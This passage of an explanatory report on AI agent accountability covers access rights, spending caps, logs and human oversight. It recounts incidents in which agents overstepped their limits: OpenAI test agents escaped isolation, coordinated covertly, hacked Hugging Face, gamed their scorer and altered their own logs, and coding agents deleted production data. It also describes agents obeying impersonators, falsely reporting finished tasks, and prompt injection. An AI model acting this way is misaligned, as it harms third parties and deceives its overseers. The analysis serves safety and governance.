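If the setup guide warned that a per-refund limit does not cap the night's total spending, all four rules make the retailer mainly responsible for the missing limit. Without that warning, control and knowledge conflict, because one company could set the limit and the other knew why it mattered. With the ten-day rule, benefit conflicts with the other three.

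The rules can serve different purposes. Blame depends on control and knowledge, not on a company's profits. Preventive work is best assigned to the party that can do it most cheaply, as long as that party also has the necessary control and information. In the refund case, the software firm should therefore enforce the ten-day rule and warn customers about the danger of an unlimited total, and the retailer should set the limit. Benefit matters mainly for deciding who pays when both parties have done their part.

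### Many hands

A company that accepts its share of responsibility may still struggle to identify who inside it is responsible. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in governments and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The causes included software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing, and no single person made all of these mistakes. Nissenbaum also criticised the habit of blaming the computer. It is easier to do this when the computer is an AI agent with a name and a job title.

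*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 with the loss of almost 200 lives. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Each individual's fault can be small even when the result is terrible, which leaves a responsibility gap if only individuals can be responsible.

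That does not show that the company was responsible. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a hurricane can also cause great damage for which few people are responsible, and nobody concludes that the hurricane is responsible. A company has to be the kind of thing that can be responsible. The philosopher Peter French argued that some companies are, because they have what he called a corporate internal decision structure. List and Pettit agree. A well-organised company can meet their conditions for holding any agent responsible, because it has procedures for gathering information, judging whether an option is permissible and acting on the judgement.

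A company can even make a decision that everyone in it disagrees with. List shows this with a court of three judges, and it could also happen at the retailer. Suppose three directors will deploy the refund agent only if it is accurate, its mistakes are recoverable and staff can supervise it, and they vote on each condition separately. One director doubts that it is accurate, another that its mistakes are recoverable and the third that staff can supervise it. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company deploys the agent, although every director thinks it fails one of the conditions.

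It would be odd to blame any of the three for judging that the agent was ready, since none of them did. The company reached that judgement through its procedure. But somebody chose the procedure, and any of the directors could have objected when they saw the result. This gives some support to Porter and colleagues' view that a company's moral responsibility is just the responsibility of its members. If nobody noticed the pattern in the votes, however, the company's failure would be larger than anything its members did wrong.

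List extends the argument to AI systems, which might one day meet the same conditions. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if somebody has agreed to take over liability for what they do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that such an agreement fills a responsibility gap only if the group can be held responsible on separate grounds. The retailer's choice to deploy the agent provides such grounds.

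### Whether blaming the firm lets people off

The danger of holding the company responsible is that it can pay a fine with its shareholders' money while the people who made the decisions keep their jobs. Thompson was wary of collective responsibility and wanted to hold officials personally responsible for their contributions.

List replies that even when a company is responsible, people in it still answer for the roles they knowingly and willingly played, whether they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. With an AI system, the corresponding roles are operating it, authorising its use and designing it. The operations director who authorised the refund agent and the software firm's engineers who designed it can both be at fault, even if the retailer is too.

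The reply is convincing as philosophy, but a board that has apologised on the company's behalf has less reason to find out which of its members ignored a warning. A company that accepts responsibility in public should therefore also establish, at least internally, who held each role.

Even if the right company pays and the right people answer for their roles, they do so after the harm. DeBardeleben accepts that organisations should be responsible for AI agents, much as they are for autopilots and medical devices, but he objects that the threat of liability affects the agent only through what the organisation does beforehand. If a contract obliged the software firm to repay all £95,000, the agent would still have issued all 500 refunds. Because the agent has nothing to lose, the firm has to meet its responsibility through controls that work before the money leaves, such as the nightly limit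 or a separate check on unusual payments. The process that proposed a payment should not also check it, because it could repeat its own mistake.

### Dividing the work inside the deploying organisation

Someone at the retailer has to put these controls in place. Section 2.2.1 of the May 2026 version of IMDA's framework illustrates how a company might divide the work among four groups.

Leaders, such as board members and department heads, set the goals for using agents. They decide which uses to permit, what data the agents may reach, and how the company manages risks and escalates problems. Product teams design the agents, test them before release, monitor them afterwards and teach people to use them responsibly. Security teams set the basic protections that every agent must have and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the company's policy and report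 faults promptly.

At the retailer, the operations director is a leader and the service staff are users. But the retailer bought its agent, so most of the product team works for the software firm. Unless the two companies agree on who monitors the agent, each may assume that the other is doing it.

IMDA advises companies that use outside suppliers to set out each side's obligations in the contract and to demand information about what the agent can do and how it handles data. It also advises them to ask for technical features such as access keys with narrow permissions and records of the agent's tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, IMDA says the company should consider using another product, building its own or giving the agent a less sensitive job.

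The duties listed for the four groups don't mention a spending limit. Leaders might set one when deciding what uses to permit, product teams might treat it as a design requirement, and security teams might include it among the basic protections. A company could copy the list and still have no limit on total spending, because each group could reasonably assume that setting one was another group's job. IMDA warns that accountability becomes diffuse when many people are involved, and offers the list only as an illustration. To use it well, the retailer would have to go through the agent's powers one by one and name who is responsible for each.

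The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore goes some way towards this in an example that IMDA includes. Its agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the application and for making sure that humans oversee it. A technology risk team advises on controls, while the developers build the application and watch for changes in the underlying models. Staff must check and approve the drafts before using them.

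Having one owner helps because the other groups know whom to ask when nobody seems to be responsible for a job. But the example is an easy one, because a bad draft does little harm until somebody relies on it, so the final check can catch what everyone else missed. The refund agent's payments leave the account at once, without a final check.

### When designer and deployer are the same company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both designer and deployer, because it had trained the models, built the testing environment and run the agents in it, and Hugging Face had no say in the test.

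The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolating the agents from the internet. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who previously worked at Meta, as saying that companies have done this kind of testing for years. Saxe considers the testing normal but thinks OpenAI should have isolated it better.

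OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet and a way to leave each other messages. At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

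OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company also failed to monitor its models' written reasoning during these tests, although it had tools to do so. OpenAI estimates that the current version of those tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were behind it until 20 July.

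An earlier warning came in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using the message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team fixed several weaknesses and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. This is the problem of many hands inside one company. The company as a whole was in a position to know more than the people dealing with the outage, because their colleagues had known about the message board for more than a month.

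OpenAI's findings also help separate the designer's responsibility from the deployer's. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, attempts to probe the limits of its environment became more common and training reinforced them, which was a failure of design. But the conditions of deployment also mattered. When OpenAI later gave models the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI was responsible for both the training and the missing safeguards, but if these had been split between two companies, each could have blamed the other.

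OpenAI is responsible on the criteria of control, knowledge and benefit, because it ran the test, had the warning and wanted the results. It also seems to have been able to prevent the incident more easily than Hugging Face, the victim, because it already had monitoring tools that it could have applied to the test. The agents did exploit flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, but some of those flaws were previously unknown.

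### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Many headlines described the agents as having gone rogue. DeBardeleben thinks this misplaces accountability. The agents kept pursuing their assigned objective after the isolation failed, and calling them rogue suggests the remedy is a better-behaved model. He would rather ask how a test came to have power over another company's systems. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that switching off safeguards is a human decision. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the word lets the company blame the model instead of saying it made a mess of an experiment.

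Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends the word in a limited sense. He told Stokel-Walker that the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He does not claim that the models had developed malicious goals of their own.

Later evidence supports Hobbhahn's description. On 22 July, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reported Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the models had never departed from their assigned goal and showed no sign of trying to mislead their users. By late August, METR and Redwood had found that the agents could already produce the test's answers before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and they had also tampered with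 the logs of their own actions.

The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to believe that they were simply following instructions. OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and perhaps outside the intended scope. Some other agents called it unethical and took no part. Cools says the system followed specific instructions in its prompt. But according to Forlini, OpenAI's report does not include the prompt, so outsiders cannot check how much it encouraged the attack.

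The agents behaved in ways that OpenAI neither ordered nor wanted, and "rogue" is a fair word for that. The word becomes misleading when people use it to answer who is responsible, because OpenAI trained the agents, reduced their safeguards and restarted the tests. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That conclusion gives OpenAI more to explain, because it also designed the models.

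It is unclear how fully OpenAI has accounted for its own decisions, because it asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the warning in May and the outage, for which the public depends largely on OpenAI's own report. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive called for the release of the details. The chief executive also called for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, which is closer to a demand for a remedy than for an explanation.

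OpenAI says it has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. If those rules had existed in May, the team that noticed the message board would have known whom to tell.

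## Access rights and authority limits

OpenAI's test agents found a way onto the internet, which OpenAI had never authorised them to use. The refund agent also did something nobody had authorised, but its own credentials already gave it the access it needed. What an agent "can do" may mean what it is able to do, what it has access to or what it has permission to do. In both cases, the damage came from a mismatch between these.

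### Ability, access and authority

An agent's capability is what it could do if nothing restricted it. This depends mainly on the underlying model, for instance whether the model can write a valid payment request. The agent's access rights come from its credentials, and its authority comes from the organisation's decisions.

The refund agent could request a refund of any amount. Its access rights covered refunds of up to £200 on any order, but its authority covered only parcels that had not moved for ten days. The refund tool accepted all 500 refunds for the coffee machines because they were within the agent's access rights, even though the retailer's policy did not allow them.

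When an agent's access is wider than its authority, an ordinary mistake is enough to cause harm. No technical barrier stops the agent from using the extra access, so the organisation depends on the agent following its instructions or on somebody noticing in time. Harm can also occur when an agent stays within its authority but relies on a broken scanner, or when a capable agent gets past a barrier.

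The usual vocabulary can hide the difference between an agent's permissions and its authority. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. It also calls the action-space "authority", which merges two things that differed in the refund case. Yet its list of possible harms includes "unauthorised actions", such as going ahead without an approval that company policy requires. An agent can do that only if its permissions exceed its authority.

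An agent can also have the authority to do a task but lack the access it needs. A retailer might tell an agent to query deliveries with a courier and forget to give it a login. Usually this only wastes time, but a capable agent may look for another way to get access. One company lost its database this way in April 2026.

### How an agent gets its access

Before the refund agent can pay anybody, someone has to decide which account it uses, how it proves it is entitled to use that account, and what the account is allowed to access. Security specialists call these identification, authentication and authorisation.

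The quickest way to give an agent an identity is to let it use a person's login. The service manager could type their own password into the agent's settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August 2026 that this has become common. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that shared credentials make it hard to establish who did what. If the agent issued 500 refunds at two in the morning, the retailer's payment log would list them under the manager's name. The agent would also have all of the manager's access, perhaps including staff records unrelated to refunds.

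NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. Section 2.1.2 of IMDA's framework similarly recommends that companies keep a central register of agents, record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user, and tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent cannot be held responsible, so its own identity would have to trace back to a person or a department.

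An agent usually proves its identity by sending a token, a long string of characters, with each request. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, like a cinema ticket. According to NIST, people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where another person or program can copy them.

Short-lived tokens reduce this danger. If the refund agent runs for half an hour each night, it needs its key for about 183 hours a year, but a key that never expires is valid for all 8,760. For the other 98% of the time, the key is useful only to someone who shouldn't have it. A token that expired after each night's run would remove most of that exposure, although it would not have prevented the coffee machine refunds, which the agent issued during its scheduled runs.

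*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes binding an agent's short-lived identity to facts that software can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking those facts at every critical operation. If the developer replaced the refund agent's model, the old identity would no longer match, and the retailer could then decide whether to give the new model the same limits as the old one.

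The token's scope is what it lets the agent access. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read tracking records and prices and return money to the card that paid for the order, but not to delete orders or send money to a new account. IMDA adds that permissions should normally expire with the session or after a set time, and that the agent shouldn't be able to pass them on.

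Least privilege is easy to apply to an agent with one job, but a general office agent may need different files every hour. IMDA concedes that most current systems grant fixed permissions that cannot change with the task, so companies tend to grant too much access. If they grant too little, the agent keeps requesting more, and NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

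### The confused deputy

Someone without access to a system can sometimes get an agent that has access to use it for them. The programmer Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it used permission it had for one purpose to serve someone else's purpose.

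Agents produce the same problem in offices. A governance specialist in healthcare gave Elsayed and Jones the example of an employee who is allowed to see patient records and builds an agent that runs with the employee's permissions. The employee then shares the agent with a colleague who is not allowed to see the records. When the colleague asks the agent for them, it provides them.

IMDA offers the rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more access than they have themselves. The employee in this example followed that rule. What the rule leaves out is the person making the request, whose permissions should count as well:

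what the agent may do for a user = what the agent may do ∩ what that user may do

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be on both lists. If the agent may read patient records and appointments, and the colleague may read appointments and invoices, the agent should answer only from the appointments. The system must therefore identify who is asking. IMDA notes that current systems struggle when an agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it.

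The formula doesn't work for customers, because no customer has permission to issue refunds and applying it to their complaints would block every refund. The agent should instead treat a complaint as a claim to check. But a language model receives instructions and evidence as the same kind of text, so a customer could write "also refund my previous order" and the agent might do it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The retailer's best protection is a refund tool that independently checks each refund against the tracking records.

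### Agents that obeyed strangers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how well agents distinguish the people they work for from everyone else. They set up six agents with email accounts and a chat server, and each agent had an owner who controlled its permissions. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

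The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and believed people who posed as an owner. Some carried out destructive commands. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One disabled its own email program to keep something confidential, without properly checking that the information was gone.

The researchers were trying to break the agents and needed only one success to establish a weakness, so the eleven case studies show that these failures happen but not how often. The agents also resisted some attacks, for instance by refusing to help fake an email. The conditions were unusually permissive, because the agents could run any command on their own machines and rewrite their own instructions. The model's judgement about whom to obey was almost the only thing preventing a stranger from using those powers. A careful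 company would not deploy an agent this way, but some companies rely on that judgement for part of their protection.

Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. The refund agent might treat a message signed "Operations Director" as genuine and accept its instruction to raise the limit to £2,000. If the refund tool enforces the limit and only the director's verified account can change it, the limit will stay the same even if the agent accepts the message.

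### Who decides what an agent can reach

Several organisations make the decisions about access, usually at different times.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of token exist, and which is the default | Tool provider | The payment company offers a refund-only key as well as a full-access key |
| Which permissions the agent asks for | System provider | The software firm asks for the refund-only key |
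| Which identity and access the agent gets | Deployer | The retailer issues the key to an account in the agent's name |
| What the agent may reach on a person's behalf | End user, within their own permissions | A member of the service staff connects their work mailbox |
| What the agent may do with its access | Deployer | The operations director sets the conditions and limits for refunds |

Each decision constrains the ones after it. If the payment company sold only full-access keys, the retailer could not apply least privilege to the key. If narrow keys existed but the setup page offered a full-access key first, the retailer could have chosen better, but the payment company would share responsibility for the mistake because many customers would predictably accept the default.

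A deployer can also refuse a supplier's defaults. According to IMDA, when the drug company MSD buys software with built-in agents, it confines those agents to that software unless it decides otherwise. MSD reasons that a supplier will have tested its agent on its own platform, but perhaps not on everything else MSD runs.

### Why a £200 limit allowed a £95,000 loss

An organisation can limit an agent's authority by purpose, such as by allowing refunds only for lost parcels. It can set a threshold for each action, cap the total over a period, or require a person's approval before certain actions. The retailer's threshold worked as intended, but nothing enforced its purpose limit.

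A threshold limits the size of each payment. An agent that makes *n* payments under a threshold of *c* can spend up to *n* × *c*, so 500 refunds of up to £200 each could have cost the retailer £100,000, slightly more than it lost.

The same £200 threshold might have been adequate for human clerks. A clerk who spent three minutes on each refund would need 25 hours to issue 500. In an eight-hour shift, the clerk could refund 160 coffee machines, worth £30,400, and would probably have asked a colleague about them within the first few hours. The time each refund took had been an unwritten limit on the total, which the retailer removed when it gave the job to an agent without changing the threshold.

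A cumulative cap replaces it. If *S* is the amount already paid that night, the tool accepts a refund *r* only when

*r* ≤ £200 and *S* + *r* ≤ £5,000

A £5,000 daily cap is safer as a rolling 24-hour total, because a cap that resets at midnight lets an agent pay out £5,000 just before midnight and another £5,000 just after. The cap should apply to the account that pays, not to each agent, or a retailer running ten copies could pay out £50,000 a day. If the cap is too low, it will delay genuine refunds after an event such as a lorry fire.

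The retailer could also limit refunds to ten per consignment until a person approves more. This would have kept the loss to £1,900, because all the coffee machines were in one consignment. It would do little about mistakes spread across many consignments, so the retailer would still want the nightly cap.

IMDA recommends requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as payments above a set amount. A threshold for each payment has the same weakness as the £200 limit. IMDA's advice to stop for unusual behaviour is more useful here. Its example is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median, and a night with ten times the usual refunds would be at least as unusual.

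Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sets approval requirements by type of task. It scores each type of IT request by how much damage an error would do, whether the error can be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The method is sensible, but its treatment of access requests is debatable. The agent handles these alone on the grounds that they are fully reversible, but withdrawing access from someone who shouldn't have had it doesn't undo the disclosure of anything they have already read.

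### Limits in prompts and limits in software

The refund tool enforces the £200 limit by comparing it with the amount requested, so it rejects a request for £250 whatever the model has written. The ten-day rule is a sentence in the prompt, the text the model receives before it produces its next request. That sentence makes the model more likely to count the days, but the software doesn't check whether it does.

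The software firm could move the rule into the refund tool. The agent would submit an order number, and the tool would look up the parcel's last movement and reject the refund if it was less than ten days ago. The tool needs to look this up itself because the agent could be wrong about how many days have passed.

IMDA advises companies to prefer limits of this kind and to block a forbidden tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. In advice on OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Shapira and colleagues used, it warns that agents may bypass or "forget" limits in a prompt.

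Some rules are hard to turn into code. For example, a retailer may want its agent to be generous to a customer who has had a bad month, but no database field records that. Such a rule has to stay in the prompt, where it may still guide the agent in situations that no programmer anticipated. IMDA suggests adding monitoring or human review wherever a limit is unreliable. An enforced cap on the agent's total spending also limits how much it can spend by misapplying the rule.

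### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The agent was supposed to be working in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the production volume, which the agent did with a single request.

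Nobody had given the agent the token it used to do the damage, so a list of the credentials PocketOS had issued to the agent would not have included it. An agent's actual access includes every usable credential in the files it can read.

The limits on the agent's authority were written in prompts. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Most programmers would see that the rule was also meant to prevent deletions like this one. The agent's reply, which Crane calls a confession, is more useful as a list of things to check, for the same reason that Anthropic stopped relying on Mythos 5's reports about itself.

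Crane blames both Cursor, for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway, for accepting the deletion without requiring confirmation. Crane argues that prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the systems that agents connect to should enforce limits. Crane also complains that every Railway token has full powers because Railway doesn't offer tokens with a limited scope.

Railway disputes this last point. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

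The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, while Crane wanted limits on what a token could do. A token for managing live web domains would presumably have to work in production, where it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, but it intended these for outside applications acting for a user. A more careful choice among the available tokens might therefore not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

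PocketOS still had some control. It left a long-lived token in a file that a coding agent could read, and it didn't find out what the token could do. But Railway is mainly responsible for the scope of the token and the instant deletion, because it knew what the token could do and could easily have prevented both problems. It could have warned every customer at once, and it already had a safeguard on its website, which delayed deletions by 48 hours, while its API carried them out immediately. PocketOS is responsible for leaving the token where the agent could find it.

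Railway has since recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes that the problem cannot happen again. The delay does prevent instant deletion, but an agent that finds an account-wide token can still request a deletion, and somebody then has to notice within 48 hours to stop it.

### Whether Amazon's outage was "user error"

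In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed after engineers let an AI coding tool make changes. The tool was Kiro, an agent that Amazon makes and sells. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

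Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon said that a role (a set of permissions) had been misconfigured, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

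The Financial Times and Amazon mostly differ over what to call the December outage, but they disagree more about a second incident. The newspaper reported that another Amazon AI tool had caused an earlier AWS outage. Amazon called that report entirely false, and a spokesperson says in GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

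Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment without them. But the permissions alone did no damage, and Kiro's choice to delete the environment was also a cause under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test.

The comparison with other tools is also weak. A conventional script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote it to do so, and an engineer working by hand has to decide to delete it. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro came up with the deletion itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recognises this difference in its security advice, which warns that agents act at machine speed and, unlike people, may not pause when something seems unusual or understand unstated policy boundaries.

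Amazon's statement does not identify who configured the role, so it isn't clear which user made the error, either. If an administrator did, the engineer who used Kiro was working with permissions that someone else had set incorrectly. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. The company, not an individual user, decides whether an agent inherits an engineer's access.

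Amazon's remedy fits this reading. It introduced staff training, which addresses mistakes by users, and mandatory peer review for access to production, which it had not required in this situation.

The evidence better supports calling the outage an access-control failure by Amazon than "user error", although an engineer may also have made a mistake. "User error" would be fair if the engineer had read and approved a clear request to delete the environment. The public accounts don't establish whether that happened, or whether the engineer had given Kiro general permission to fix the problem. Amazon has a commercial interest in protecting Kiro's reputation, and the newspaper relied on unnamed employees, some of whom doubted the tools. But this conclusion depends little on the employees' accounts, because Amazon itself blames the permissions.

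### Guidance that is still in progress

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The guidance is voluntary, and IMDA presents its advice on agent identity as interim good practice while the industry develops better standards.

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) mostly asked questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that about 650 responses had arrived, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Most respondents who addressed standards wanted to adapt existing ones rather than start again.

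One reader of NIST's August post doubted that this would be enough, commenting that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The refund case illustrates the objection, since better identity checks would have confirmed the agent's identity but not stopped the payments. Narrower permissions can reduce this problem, but any agent allowed to issue refunds can still issue a wrong one.

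NIST's next publication, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), partly addresses the objection. Published in October, it sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. For the refund agent, this means that the model may propose any payment, but separate software with fixed rules decides whether to allow it. NIST also wants people involved when the stakes rise, and a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

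NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle. It still invites comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI). NIST plans to test the principles with commercial products and then publish a practical guide with worked examples. Until then, a company deploying an agent has to decide how long an access token should last and how much the agent may spend in a night.

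## Monitoring and the people assigned to oversee

Even with a £5,000 cap, the refund agent could mistakenly pay out nearly that much every night until somebody noticed. At the retailer, the service manager is responsible for noticing. But "supervises the agent" could describe at least three different jobs, and each needs different tools.

### Three kinds of oversight

The manager could approve each refund before the agent pays it, or watch the refunds go out and be able to stop them. The retailer could instead set terms in advance, let the agent work and inspect the results afterwards.

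| Kind of oversight | What the person needs | What the logs must show | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Time and evidence to judge every proposal | The proposal, the evidence the person saw, their decision and its time | The manager opens the tracking record before each payment |
| Watching with the power to stop | Steady attention or a prompt alert, and a stop that works at once | Actions as they happen, with a flag on unusual ones | Somebody on call gets an alert at two in the morning |
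| Setting terms and inspecting afterwards | Foresight about what could go wrong, and time to look for patterns | A complete record that a person can search and compare with the terms | The director sets the rules, and the manager reviews each week's refunds by courier and consignment |

Approval by a person can block a wrong payment before the money leaves, but it slows the agent to that person's pace. Watching the agent as it works lets it stay fast, but limits harm only if the watcher can react before the harm spreads. Inspection afterwards comes too late to prevent a single large loss, so it works best for harm that builds up slowly or that the company can undo.

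IMDA describes a similar scale, in which a person approves every action, approves only critical steps, or audits the agent's work afterwards. A company can combine these approaches. The retailer might inspect ordinary refunds once a week and require approval for the eleventh refund from any one consignment.

### Who provides and keeps the logs

All three kinds of oversight depend on records. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a record that runs from the source data, through the system's inferences and decisions, to the action and its effects. In the coffee machine case, the record would include the depot notice, the model version and instructions in use that night, the classification of each parcel, the refund requests and the payments. Someone who saw only a morning summary of orders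 and amounts could tell that something had gone wrong, but not where.

No single company has the whole record. The courier keeps the depot notice and the payment company keeps the payment records, but only the software firm's product can record what the agent read and requested, so the software firm has to build the logging. The retailer has to switch it on, decide how long to keep the logs and give the manager access. The retailer should also keep its own copy, so that it can investigate a failure without having to ask for evidence from a company that might be at fault.

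The agent should not be able to alter the logs. OpenAI's test agents altered the records of their own actions. IMDA recommends preserving records of failures so that nobody can delete them, and giving priority to high-risk activities such as payments. It also warns that agents produce more logs than people can easily use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes the same point about a system that produces a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read.

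Companies can use automatic alerts to narrow down what overseers need to check. IMDA suggests saving minor alerts for a scheduled review and pausing the agent for serious ones. It also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

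### Ninety seconds for each proposal

In another invented example, an agent proposes refunds and credits, and one reviewer has to approve or reject 300 proposals in a 7.5-hour day. With no breaks, the reviewer has 90 seconds for each. If 1% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the number that get through each day is

300 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 1.2

The retailer has paid for a full day of human review and still makes about one wrong payment a day. The 60% catch rate may be too high, since managers who reviewed documents in a study by Wiles and colleagues caught about 41% of the planted errors, although their task was different.

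Telling the reviewer to be more careful would not help much. If a proper check of the order, the tracking record and the customer's message takes five minutes, 300 checks take 25 hours, so the retailer needs four reviewers.

It is also hard to tell from the decisions whether the reviewer is doing the job well. This reviewer rejects about two proposals a day. A perfect reviewer would reject three, and someone who approved everything without looking would reject none. All three approve at least 99% of the proposals.

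### What people do with approval requests

Software developers are a useful group to study because coding agents ask them for permission many times a day. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the respondents are probably less careful than they reported.

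About three-quarters of developers said they looked more closely when an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But developers can be less careful under a deadline. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some code, reading none of it, and shipping it once it passed a test.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of an agent's requests may deserve approval. The answers in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) are more worrying, though they come from only 16 people. Three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away.

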